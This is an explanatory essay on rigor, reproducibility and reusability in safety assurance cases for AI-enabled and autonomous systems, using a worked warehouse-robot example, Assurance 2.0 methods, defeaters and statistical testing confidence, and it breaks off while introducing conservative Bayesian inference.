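# Rigor, reproducibility and reusability in the safety assurance of AI and autonomous systems

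## What an assurance case is and what the three demands ask of it

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Companies write such cases for offshore platforms, medical devices and road vehicles, and increasingly for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) and for autonomous systems, which act without direct control by a human operator. The reader is usually a regulator, a buyer or someone else who must decide whether the system may go into service.

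Three demands on these arguments matter especially for AI and autonomous systems. The argument should be rigorous. People who check the same claim in different ways should reach the same verdict. The argument should also still hold, or at least be repairable, when the system is updated or used somewhere new.

Assurance is the broader term. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, quote its definition from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026: "grounds for justified confidence that a claim is or will be achieved". Under this definition, the confidence must be justified. Warehouse staff may feel sure of a robot because it has never hit anyone, but a month without a collision does little to justify their confidence.

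*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues at the US Department of Defense, uses a wider definition. It requires grounds for "sufficient" confidence that an AI system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, within its defined scope and throughout its life. This covers usefulness as well as safety, and it continues to apply after approval. But confidence is "sufficient" when it satisfies the relevant stakeholders, who may be too easily satisfied. "Justified" ties confidence to the evidence instead. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a plain-language guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, adds that people also need a way to describe how much confidence they have.

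Safety cases attracted much more interest after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when explosions and fire on a North Sea oil platform killed 165 people on board. As McGeorge and Glomsrud recount, the public inquiry called for operators to present their safety assessment as a safety case, and to update it regularly and after any major change of circumstances. The requirement to keep a safety case current therefore long predates the assurance of neural networks.

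### A small case: the robot that must stop

Suppose a warehouse operator wants to run a wheeled robot in aisles where people also walk. All figures in this example are invented. The top claim in the assurance case is that the robot stops before it touches a person. A claim is a statement about the system or its environment that is either true or false. "The robot is safe" is a poor claim because nobody could say what would make it false.

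The claim also needs a context: a description of the system, its surroundings and its intended use. Here the context is one dry, well-lit warehouse with adults on foot, and a robot that travels at 1 metre per second or less. Three subclaims support the top claim, each with its own evidence, which is the material from outside the argument that gives a reason to believe it:

- **Detection.** The robot registers every person by the time that person is 2.0 metres away. The evidence is a log of 10,000 test approaches.
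- **Reaction.** The brakes engage within 0.2 seconds of that moment. The evidence is a set of timing measurements.
- **Braking.** From 1 metre per second, fully loaded, the robot slows evenly and stops within 0.4 seconds. The evidence is a series of brake tests on the warehouse floor.

The argument step is the reasoning that links these subclaims to the top claim, and here it is arithmetic. The robot rolls 0.2 metres before the brakes engage, then another 0.2 metres as it brakes for 0.4 seconds at an average of 0.5 metres per second. Over the full 0.6 seconds, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres. Together they close 1.36 of the original 2.0 metres, so 0.64 metres remain when the robot stops.

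The calculation is correct, but it proves the top claim only if nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second and nobody steps out from behind a shelf at close range. These conditions are side claims. A blind corner halfway down the aisle would be a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the argument.

McGeorge and Glomsrud, following the terms of the ISO standard, say that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in each premise and on a stated justification for the reasoning step. Without the justification, they write, the validity of the conclusion "remains undefined". For the robot, someone has to explain why assuming that it brakes evenly is a good enough model of what its wheels do on that floor.

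Evidence and reasoning can fail in different ways. A miscalibrated sensor can make the brake log wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. On SRI's web page about assurance cases, the computer scientist John Rushby proposes that assessors use the methods of epistemology, the study of what counts as knowledge, to judge evidence about the system, and logic to judge the reasoning based on that evidence.

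### Two ways of drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the leaves. The two common notations both use ideas from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who looked for what good arguments in different fields have in common.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has the three kinds of element it is named after. Claims are assertions about the system or its parts, and evidence sits at the bottom. Arguments link the two by explaining why the evidence or subclaims are enough to support the claim above. For the robot, the sum of distances and the reasons for trusting it would go into an argument element just below the top claim.

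Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more kinds of element. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy, here "add up the distances that the robot and the person travel". An oval marked with a J holds the justification, and separate elements hold context and assumptions. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which applies this style of argument to a computer model of UK airspace, explains that a strategy only groups claims and evidence into strands and makes no substantive claim of its own.

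A diagram in either notation makes a missing piece easier to spot, but it cannot show whether the argument is any good. McGeorge and Glomsrud report from industrial practice that people also clutter these diagrams with nonessential detail by putting work processes, project plans and models of the system into the argument. Their first rule of thumb is to use arguments only for argumentation.

### The three demands

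Rigor, reproducibility and reusability are a convenient grouping, not an established standard. Each term has its own history, and writers on assurance use the terms loosely, so they are worth defining.

**Rigor** is the degree to which every step and every piece of evidence is explicit, checked and open to challenge. The demand for it comes from the engineering of critical systems, where a failure can kill people or expose secrets. The 2012 edition of the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, distinguishes rigor from scope and depth as ways to increase the effort put into an evaluation. Evaluators widen the scope by examining more of the product, add depth by examining its design in finer detail, and add rigor by working in a more structured and formal way. For the robot, testing the charging dock as well as the brakes would widen the scope,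 while writing down why the brake tests cover every load the robot will carry would add rigor.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter practice, recommends that the steps of an assurance case's argument be deductive wherever possible, so that true subclaims guarantee the claim above them. Doubts then become visible. The obvious objection is the effort this takes. McGeorge and Glomsrud warn that cases for complex systems easily become "too rigorous" and hard to maintain. Much of the detail they want to remove, such as project plans, is not part of the argument, so removing it does not reduce rigor as defined here. The objection still holds in part, because every side claim that an engineer writes down needs its own support, which takes work to provide.

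**Reproducibility** is agreement in the verdict on a claim when someone checks it again by other means. The idea comes from experimental science, where a finding counts for little until others can obtain it too. In assurance it covers three kinds of agreement:

- Agreement between methods: a calculation and a physical brake test both support the claim that the robot stops in time.
- Agreement between runs or tools: the brake test gives the same verdict on Tuesday as on Monday, or two simulators give the same verdict.
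- Agreement between assessors: two inspectors who read the same case both accept it, or both reject it.

Any one of these can hold while the others fail. A simulator with the wrong value for floor friction will return the same wrong answer every time it runs. Two inspectors who trained under the same teacher may miss the same problems.

Agreement between checks also means little unless they concern the same claim. Kapusta and colleagues describe a penetration-testing team that looks only for familiar software vulnerabilities and a safety board that considers only a robot's mechanical reliability. Both groups may report favourably without checking whether a doctored sensor image could make the robot move dangerously. Their reports would not count as a reproduced verdict, because the two groups assessed different claims.

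Writers on AI often use "reproducibility" in other senses. PANELFIT's *Reliability and reproducibility*, a European guidance page, applies the word to an AI system's own results, so a robot that fails to brake in the same way every time would count as reproducible. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier work that is closer to the meaning used here. Results reproducibility means that a fresh implementation of a method gives statistically similar values, while inferential reproducibility means that varied experimental set-ups lead to similar conclusions. Inferential reproducibility is the closer of the two because a verdict on a safety claim is a conclusion. For example, two brake tests may give stopping times of 0.37 and 0.39 seconds, and both results support the claim that the robot stops within 0.4 seconds.

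Common Criteria (2022), the later edition of the security standard, sets "objective and repeatable results" as the goal of evaluation but does not treat objectivity and repeatability as absolutes. Many of its criteria require expert judgement, which makes consistency harder to achieve, and using the latest techniques can reduce repeatability.

**Reusability** is the degree to which people can carry an argument to another context or a later version without losing its validity. Programmers do something similar when they build new systems from parts that already work. In assurance, people can reuse argument patterns, which are argument structures with blanks for the particulars. Smartcard evaluation under the Common Criteria is a working example. Evaluators assess the chip once, then reuse those results when they evaluate a product that adds new software to it, concentrating on the software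 and how it relates to the chip.

Reusing an assurance case in a new context raises different problems from reusing it for a later version of the system. Suppose a hospital buys the same robot for a corridor where staff sometimes run at 3 metres per second. In the 0.6 seconds before the robot stops, a running nurse covers 1.8 metres and the robot travels 0.4 metres. The argument fails because their combined 2.2 metres exceeds the 2.0 metres at which the robot detects people.

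Now suppose the robot stays in the warehouse, but the manufacturer raises its top speed to 1.5 metres per second with the same brakes. The robot needs 0.6 seconds of braking instead of 0.4, and it travels 0.75 metres in all. Over the full 0.8 seconds a walking person covers 1.28 metres. The total is 2.03 metres, so the argument fails by three centimetres. People in the warehouse still behave as assumed, unlike those in the hospital, but the argument fails because the old brake evidence does not apply to the faster robot.

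Under Common Criteria, risk owners have to check three things before relying on an evaluation's results: that their security problem matches the one in the evaluation, that their operating environment does too, and that they have followed the developer's guidance. If the developer later fixes a vulnerability in the product, the old results may no longer be valid, and keeping the assurance requires a new evaluation.

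The demands affect one another. According to *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022), engineers can adapt rigorous assurance cases faster and more efficiently as needs change. The robot example makes this plausible. The hospital's engineers can find the problem within minutes because somebody wrote down the figure of 1.6 metres per second, which gives them a specific line to question. But writing down more assumptions also gives later engineers more to recheck, so the expected saving doesn't follow from the definition and needs to be tested.

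### Why learned behaviour strains all three

Suppose now that the robot's detector is a neural network instead of a simple laser scanner. Its behaviour then comes from training on example images rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that assurance for such systems has gaps to close before it can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems.

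Rigor suffers because nobody has a complete specification. A tester knows exactly what to check for "stops within 0.4 seconds", but not for "recognises every person", because no list covers all the ways a person can look to a camera. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a US workshop series, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification. Trained networks are also hard to understand. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that testing alone is not enough. Kapusta and colleagues note that there is typically no formal theory that guarantees the behaviour of modern networks, and that a small disturbance of the input can change the output drastically.

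Reproducibility is difficult because test results depend on the data. If nobody crouched during the 10,000 test approaches, a perfect score is no evidence that the network will detect a person who kneels to pick up a box. A second team testing the same network on different images may reach a different verdict, even if both teams do their work properly. Nguyen adds that different implementations of one learning algorithm can differ significantly in performance, so a retrained detector may not behave like its predecessor.

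According to the same essay, AI experiments are easier to repeat than most because code, data and models are easy to copy. Rerunning a test is therefore often the easy part. Nguyen finds that broader conclusions are more fragile, and that researchers often change their minds about which method performs best when the experimental settings change.

A reusable assurance case has to cope with changes in both the system and its environment. Developers retrain the network, and some systems keep learning in service. Topcu and colleagues expect the environments of autonomous systems to evolve over time and sometimes to change abruptly, and they describe assurance as "context-dependent and not once and for all". Kapusta and colleagues conclude that any declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*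 (2025), a paper on autonomous inspection robots, attributes fragmented and hard-to-maintain arguments to developers keeping evidence from before deployment separate from evidence gathered in use.

A small change in the workplace can invalidate the robot's assurance case even if its software stays the same. If the warehouse hands out hooded winter coats, and the network then recognises people only at 1.3 metres, the robot stops too late, because it needs 1.36 metres.

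## Making each step of the argument checkable

An argument step is deductive if the truth of its subclaims guarantees the parent claim, and inductive if it only makes the parent claim more likely. For the warehouse robot, the step from the subclaims about detection, reaction and braking to the claim "the robot stops before it touches a person" is inductive until somebody rules out people stepping out from behind a shelf.

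*CoDefeater* (2024), a study of using language models to help find flaws in assurance cases, describes inductive steps as typical in practice. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby wrote *Assurance 2.0* partly to change this, and they accept inductive steps in a finished case only where engineers can find no alternative. They explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that if the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the parent claim, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. Reviewers cannot examine a missing subclaim, and it may conceal a safety flaw.

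The result looks like a proof written in ordinary sentences. Unlike the premises of a mathematical proof, its premises are plausible rather than certain, so its conclusion is only plausible too. This style is called Natural Language Deductivism, a name that began as an insult but that Bloomfield and Rushby adopt "with pride".

They accept that engineers will need inductive steps while a system is still being developed. For these steps, they suggest a placeholder side claim that reads "something missing here". The placeholder makes the step formally deductive, but no evidence supports the claim, so the gap stays visible until someone fills it.

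### How a side claim closes a gap

Suppose engineers claim that their test process is sound and support this with three subclaims: the test procedure is sound, the software they tested is the software that will go into service, and the test oracle, which decides whether the outcome of a test was correct, is sound. All three could be true and the process still unsound, for instance if the testers chose only easy cases. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a side claim that the three subclaims cover every threat to soundness. A reviewer who thinks of the easy cases can then show that the side claim is false, and the engineers have to add a fourth subclaim.

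The step has the logical form "if the side claim and all the subclaims are true, then the parent claim is true." The side claim therefore works like any other subclaim and needs its own support, but engineers draw it to one side because it concerns the reasoning. When a step goes through a list of hazards one by one, the side claim is that the list is complete and that the engineers considered the hazards both individually and in combination. A record that they diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis might support this claim.

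Splitting a claim into subclaims correctly can be harder than it looks. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) discusses systems with two redundant parts, either of which is enough for safety. A robot with two brakes would be an example. A valid split of the claim that the robot stops has three subclaims, all of them required: one for brake A alone, one for brake B alone and one for both together. If the engineers instead wrote that the robot stops if brake A works or brake B works, they could argue for brake A alone, although nobody knows in advance which brake will be working. They would also never consider whether the two brakes interfere with each other.

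### Five kinds of step

In older assurance cases, engineers could connect claims in any way they liked. Assurance 2.0 restricts them to five kinds of step, which Bloomfield and Rushby call building blocks. The robot's case could use all of them:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise: "the robot is safe around people" becomes "the robot stops before it touches a person".
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another: the delivered robots brake as well as the prototype, because they have the same brakes and carry the same load.
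- **Decomposition** splits a claim over parts, hazards or periods of time: the robot is safe in the warehouse if it is safe in each of the aisles.
- **Calculation** works out a value from other values: 2.0 metres minus 1.36 metres leaves 0.64 metres.
- **Evidence incorporation** ties a claim to an observation: the brake log supports the claim that the robot stopped within 0.4 seconds in every test.

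In a typical case, concretion steps near the top define what the claim means. Below them, in roughly this order, substitution steps lead from general models of the system to the actual equipment, decomposition and calculation steps break the argument into parts, and evidence supports the claims at the bottom.

Bloomfield and Rushby usually want two steps between a piece of evidence and the claim it serves. The lower step supports a claim about "something measured", such as the results of a review. The upper step, usually a substitution, leads from there to "something useful", such as the claim that the requirements are correct. Their example comes from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes on returning planes to decide where to add armour. There were 1.73 holes per square foot on the fuselage and 1.11 on the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded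 that planes with heavy engine damage had not returned, so he advised putting the armour where there were no holes rather than on the fuselage. Someone who has to write down the step from the measured claim about damage to the useful claim about survival is more likely to notice that all the data came from planes that survived.

### Why "passed N tests" is not enough

The longest example in *Assurance 2.0* concerns a reliability claim of a kind found in some nuclear safety cases. Engineers test a system with random demands that follow its operational profile, the distribution of situations it will meet in use. They want to conclude from the results that its probability of failure on demand is acceptably low.

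In the first version of the argument, the test report supports the reliability claim directly. That step combines extracting facts from the report with interpreting them, so a reviewer can't tell which part to question. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore split it in two. An evidence step supports the claim that the system "passed N tests". A substitution step then leads from that claim to the reliability claim, with a side claim that the statistical model is valid and that the engineers have applied it correctly.

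They then ask whether an unreliable system could have produced the same evidence. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. So they change the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

An example shows what each part of the new wording does. Suppose N is 50 and a bad system fails one demand in ten at random. It collects 50 passes after about 56 demands on average, so "passed 50 tests" barely distinguishes it from a good system. Its chance of passing the first 50 demands without a failure is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent, so the word "successive" makes the evidence much stronger. But a tester could keep going until a run of 50 passes turned up, which takes about 1,930 demands on average, and report only that run. The words "and no other failures" rule this out.

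The next challenge is whether the engineers carried out the tests properly. Bloomfield and Rushby respond with a second branch of the argument, which covers the soundness of the oracle and the rest of the test process. They find weak evidence here too, because someone has checked the oracle thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed "a little". Without more information about those changes, the old check gives no reason to trust the oracle's verdicts on the new requirements.

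### Looking for defeaters, and knowing when to stop

The outdated oracle check is an undercutting defeater. It shows that the support for a claim is inadequate, but the claim may still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the robot bumping into somebody. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) instead uses "undermining" for doubts about evidence and keeps "undercutting" for flaws in the reasoning. Under those definitions, a miscalibrated brake sensor is an undermining defeater, whereas in Assurance 2.0 it is an undercutting one.

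*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that all safety engineers question their own arguments, but often implicitly. In Assurance 2.0, they record each doubt by attaching it to the relevant part of the argument diagram. The doubt may at first be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", but the claim it affects then counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Somebody must then investigate. If the doubt is justified, the engineers must change the argument and perhaps the system. If they refute it, the claim counts as supported again, and they can keep the exchange as a comment for later readers.

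Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues set out, a false subclaim in an ordinary step makes the parent claim unsupported, not false. The robot may be safe even though one argument for its safety has failed. Concluding that it is unsafe would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which means reasoning from "if A then B" and "not A" to "not B".

They demonstrate the procedure with a newly installed electric light. The top claim, that the light is OK, rests on three subclaims about the bulb, the switch and the wiring. A reviewer objects that these are not enough, because a part that works today may soon fail. The engineers can refute this for the bulb, since it is a long-life LED, but they have not looked into the switch or the wiring, so the objection stands and the top claim is unsupported. The remedy is to define "OK" as meaning that the light works now and that the owner can expect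 it to keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use.

Engineers can also look for defeaters by arguing the opposite. A counterclaim is the negation of a claim, and a countercase is a whole assurance case for the negation of the top claim. *Assurance 2.0* suggests giving the countercase to a separate team. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. But a fully independent team may build an argument so different that its objections don't apply to the original. Eliminative argumentation makes refutation the main method. Its users start from the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason it could be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby mention its successful use on the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

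All of this serves the indefeasibility criterion, which a finished case has to meet. A belief is indefeasible if its justification is so strong that no new information would change the belief. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby gives a more realistic version, in which we cannot imagine any such information. He calls indefeasibility a criterion for justification rather than knowledge, because certainty about the truth would require omniscience.

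The criterion also determines when engineers may stop searching for defeaters. They must have refuted each defeater they found or openly accepted it as a residual doubt, and they must be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the first condition to the most capable AI models, treating a case as incomplete and its top claim as unsupported until every potential defeater has been resolved or recorded as a residual doubt. Engineers may have to resume the search after deployment, when people discover new threats.

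Nobody may accept a residual doubt merely because it is inconvenient. Bloomfield and Rushby grade residual doubts by the risk they pose:

- A **significant** doubt is above the threshold for concern on its own. Engineers have to treat it as a defeater and remove or mitigate it.
- A **minor** doubt is below the threshold, but many such doubts together could exceed it. If human reviewers have to settle questions that an automatic code analyser left open, ten of them may be acceptable and a hundred not.
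- **Manageable** doubts are minor ones whose number and combined severity stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible** doubts stay below it even in large numbers, like an analyser's warnings about programming style.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the end.

This stopping rule depends on what people can imagine, so a team with little imagination or little time will become confident sooner than a good team. To address this, Bloomfield and Rushby propose making the search systematic, as engineers already do for hazards, and having reviewers challenge each side claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of defeaters that serve only to inflate confidence, and recommends recording the reason whenever someone dismisses a defeater, so that reviewers can check it. Engineers can also quantify their confidence, but Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*,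 keep indefeasibility and the examination of doubts as the primary criteria.

### What software can check

Software can take over part of this work because an argument's validity can be checked separately from its soundness. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever its words mean, and sound if the premises are also true. In Assurance 2.0, validity depends on the shape of the diagram, which must have a single top claim, with every part connected to it and every branch ending in evidence, an assumption, an accepted residual doubt or a reference to a separate case.

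Clarissa, a research toolset for Assurance 2.0, checks validity automatically. It cannot check soundness because it does not interpret the sentences in the argument's boxes, and it treats every step as sound unless a person attaches a defeater. The tool therefore gives the same result for an argument that nobody has read critically as for one that has held up under hostile review.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, try to use software to analyse some of the meaning of an assurance case. Engineers label each statement with an object, a property and an environment. In a case about an open-source drone autopilot, for example, they label "ArduCopter Software is fit for purpose in its Intended Environment" with the object "ArduCopter software", the property "fit for purpose" and the drone's intended environment.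 A plug-in translates the labelled case into a logic program. The reasoning system s(CASP) then takes the top claim as a query and works backwards through the rules to try to derive it. If it can't, engineers run the negated query to get an explanation of the failure.

With this set-up the team can look for several kinds of fault:

- unresolved defeaters that block the top claim;
- contradictions, such as one claim that a component has no vulnerabilities and another that it has residual security risks;
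- missing properties, for instance a case which shows that the drone software meets its intent and is correct, but not that it is free of harmful side effects;
- gaps in a series, such as a security assessment that nobody has marked as complete when the rules require it of every assessment;
- reusable argument fragments that engineers have filled in wrongly or that conflict with one another.

People have to write nearly everything these checks depend on. s(CASP) can find a contradiction between "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" only because someone wrote a rule that the two exclude each other. It also depends on the labels matching the sentences and the evidence being genuine. Murugesan and colleagues added language models to propose the labels, but describe that support as limited so far. They report positive feedback from people who wrote and evaluated cases in avionics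 and nuclear power, which suggests that the checks are useful but doesn't show how many real faults the checks catch or miss.

Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanised Assurance Cases with Integrated Formal Methods in Isabelle*, combine an assurance case with mathematical proof. Isabelle is a program that checks proofs, and the team extended it to process documents containing claims, evidence and the links between them. If an engineer links a claim to one that doesn't exist, Isabelle immediately shows an error. If someone changes a definition or a piece of evidence, Isabelle rechecks whatever depends on it.

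Their example is Tokeneer, a station that controls the door of a secure area. It reads a visitor's token and, if necessary, a fingerprint before it unlocks the door. The team took the first of Tokeneer's six security requirements and proved the part that concerns ordinary users. They modelled the station as a machine with states such as "waiting for finger" and "waiting for entry", and proved that no entry operation breaks certain conditions. One condition is that the machine waits for entry only after a valid fingerprint or with a valid authorisation certificate. They then worked backwards from an unlocked latch to find what must have been true just before. This showed that a locked latch opens only if the visitor has either a valid token and a matching fingerprint, or a valid authorisation certificate.

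In the assurance case, this proof supports one of three subclaims. The other two are that the mathematical model correctly describes Tokeneer and that the formula correctly expresses the original English requirement. Isabelle can check that both subclaims are present, but Nemouchi and colleagues expect informal review to support them.

### Objections and replies

Critics can object that formality makes a false premise look credible, and the history of Tokeneer lends this objection some support. Its original developers used formal methods throughout, and it reached assurance level 5 of 7 in the Common Criteria. Nemouchi and colleagues report that other researchers later found defects in the program and provoked anomalous behaviour by testing it outside the conditions the developers had anticipated.

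The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are a more serious example of a problem above the level of the software. MCAS, an automatic function, pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain manoeuvres. Rushby explains on the SRI web page that Boeing first designed it to act only when both the angle of the airflow and the g-forces passed a limit. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could trigger it. As far as Rushby could tell, the software met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes.

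Bloomfield and Rushby concede the general point. They quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who said that whether a specification does something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument". In their method a proof is therefore one item of evidence. Other parts of the case have to show that the model matches the real system, that the requirements are the right ones, that the engineers verified the version now in use and that their tools are trustworthy. For MCAS, somebody would have had to defend the claim that a single sensor was enough. This reply is good but limited, because stating a false premise explicitly lets reviewers challenge it but doesn't ensure that they will.

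A more practical complaint is that assurance cases can become cluttered. McGeorge and Glomsrud advise engineers to keep project plans out of arguments, cite established methods and use the results as evidence, divide complex cases into modules that people can assure separately, and give the case the same structure as the system. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly advise building cases largely from reusable pieces of argument. The record of old defeaters can also add clutter. The SRI researcher Natarajan Shankar holds that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", while some evaluators want to see which objections the developers considered. Clarissa can hide or show the defeaters.

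Bloomfield and Rushby also say that rigor makes cases simpler, because engineers have fewer kinds of step to choose from and know what each one requires. They have had some success training engineers and managers with these ideas. That makes the claim plausible, but a comparison of similar cases written with and without this rigor would be needed to show that the simplicity saves more work than supporting every side claim adds.

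The most serious worry is that making an argument deductive only moves the doubt elsewhere. An engineer who used to write "we have dealt with every hazard we found, so the robot is probably safe" now writes "we have dealt with every hazard we found, and we found them all, so the robot is safe". The second version is logically valid, but the side claim "we found them all" leaves just as much doubt as "probably" did, and nobody has learned anything new about the robot.

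That is true, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not promise otherwise. But their method produces a specific claim that somebody has to defend. A reviewer can ask who looked for the hazards and by what method, attach a defeater to the side claim, and see which conclusions depend on it. A reviewer can't do this when the step is only qualified with "probably". The new form also makes it harder to approve a system by default. Suppose the robot's detector is a neural network, and the side claim is that the test images cover every way a person can appear in the aisle. If the engineers cannot support that claim, and a missed person could be badly hurt, the doubt is significant. Under the rules for residual doubts, they may not note it and carry on. They have to find better evidence, change the robot or make a weaker claim, for instance by keeping people out of the aisles while it moves.

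## Weighing evidence and calculating confidence

An engineer can judge evidence by asking how it would have looked if the claim were false. Suppose a robot's detector passes a test in an empty, brightly lit aisle. If a poor detector would probably have passed too, the result gives little reason to trust this one.

### How much one piece of evidence counts

Call the claim c and the evidence e. P(e|c) is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|not c) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Both are subjective probabilities, which express a person's judgement on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on comparing them during the Second World War, and *Assurance 2.0* gives Good's measure of the weight of evidence:

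log [ P(e|c) / P(e|not c) ]

A popular alternative comes from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim:

[ P(e|c) − P(e|not c) ] / [ P(e|c) + P(e|not c) ]

The score for a piece of evidence runs from −1 to 1. Strong evidence for the claim scores close to 1, weak evidence scores close to zero, and evidence against the claim scores below zero.

Suppose a good detector passes the bright-aisle test with probability 0.9 and a poor one with probability 0.6. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. The engineers design a harder test with dim light and crouching people, which a good detector still passes with probability 0.9 but a poor one passes with probability 0.1. The measure rises to 0.8 divided by 1.0, or 0.8. Good's measure, with natural logarithms, rises from 0.41 to 2.20. Someone who at first thought the detector was as likely to be poor as good should be 60 per cent confident that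 it is good after it passes the easy test, or 90 per cent after it passes the hard one.

The probability of a claim, given the evidence, can be high just because people already believed the claim. Someone who was 95 per cent sure of the detector before the easy test should be about 97 per cent sure afterwards, and nearly all of that confidence was there at the start. *Assurance 2.0* also points out that people usually find it easier to estimate how likely an observation is, given some state of the world, than how likely that state is, given the observation.

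The manifesto applies the measure to the test oracle's validation, which the engineers had done only against the previous version of the system. The oracle would have done just as well in that validation whether or not it handles the new requirements correctly. The two likelihoods are therefore equal, so the numerator and the measure are both zero. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence, as it stands, is "of no value".

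Exactly zero is slightly too low, because a team that built one sound oracle is presumably more likely than most to have updated it properly. But this is an argument about the team, and the engineers would have to state it explicitly. They would do better to identify which of the oracle's checks the new requirements affect and validate those again.

In most cases *Assurance 2.0* does not require numbers, and ratings of "low", "medium" and "high" are enough. The method also doesn't set a score above which evidence is sufficient. Steve Barrett and colleagues, who applied it to an AI model in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, presume that the threshold has to depend on how critical the system is. The measures are therefore better at identifying worthless evidence than at showing that good evidence is sufficient.

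### How many failure-free tests are enough

When engineers test a system on random demands from its operational profile, they can calculate one of the likelihoods instead of guessing it. Suppose they claim that the robot fails to stop for fewer than one in 1,000 people who step into its path. Each such person counts as one demand, so the claim is that the probability of failure per demand, p, is below 0.001.

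A robot that fails with probability p gets through one demand with probability 1 − p. If the demands are independent of one another, it gets through N of them with probability (1 − p)^N. A worse robot has a smaller chance. For a confidence level C, the engineers want this chance to be no more than 1 − C. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free demands they need:

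N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot's probability of failure per demand, p, is no more than 0.001, the number of failure-free demands needed is ln(0.05) divided by ln(0.999). That is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the robot must handle 2,995 demands without a failure. A limit ten times stricter requires 29,956. At 95 per cent confidence, the number is close to 3 divided by p when p is small. A claim of one failure in a billion demands would therefore take about three billion tests, so testing cannot be the only support for it.

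If the robot fails once in the 2,995 demands, confidence that it meets the limit drops from 95 to about 80 per cent. A test plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 demands to give 95 per cent confidence, and the engineers must choose that plan in advance. If they plan for 2,995 and extend the test to 4,742 only after a failure, a robot exactly at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. Engineers will usually repair the fault, which means the earlier demands tested a different version. They must then restart the count unless they can show that the repair changed nothing else.

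The result also holds only for the operational profile that the tests followed. For example, a robot might miss upright people once in 10,000 demands and crouching people once in 200. In a warehouse where 2 per cent of the people it meets are crouching, its overall probability of failure is about 0.0002, well within the limit. If the manager then moves the popular goods to the bottom shelves and the share of people crouching rises to 30 per cent, the probability of failure rises to about 0.0016, which is over the limit, even though the robot has not changed. The original tests were unlikely to reveal this problem, because only about 60 of the 2,995 demands involved a crouching person, and 60 failure-free demands support a limit of only about one failure in 20.

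### Adding what people already believe

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a robot that fails to meet the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, but a robot that passes isn't necessarily 95 per cent likely to meet the limit. Suppose a factory builds ten robots, nine of which fail once in 1,000 demands on average, while the tenth never fails. If each of the nine bad robots has a 5 per cent chance of passing, an average of 0.45 of them pass along with the good one, so about 31 per cent of the robots that pass are bad.

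Bayesian inference takes into account what the assessor believed before testing. The assessor states this belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. Few people can honestly supply a prior in that much detail, and two priors that seem to fit the same vague belief can lead to quite different conclusions.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less from the assessor, who states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs is least favourable to the claim. For instance, an assessor may be 90 per cent confident, because of how the engineers designed and checked the robot, that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and state no other beliefs. The claim they want to support is still that it fails at most once in 1,000.

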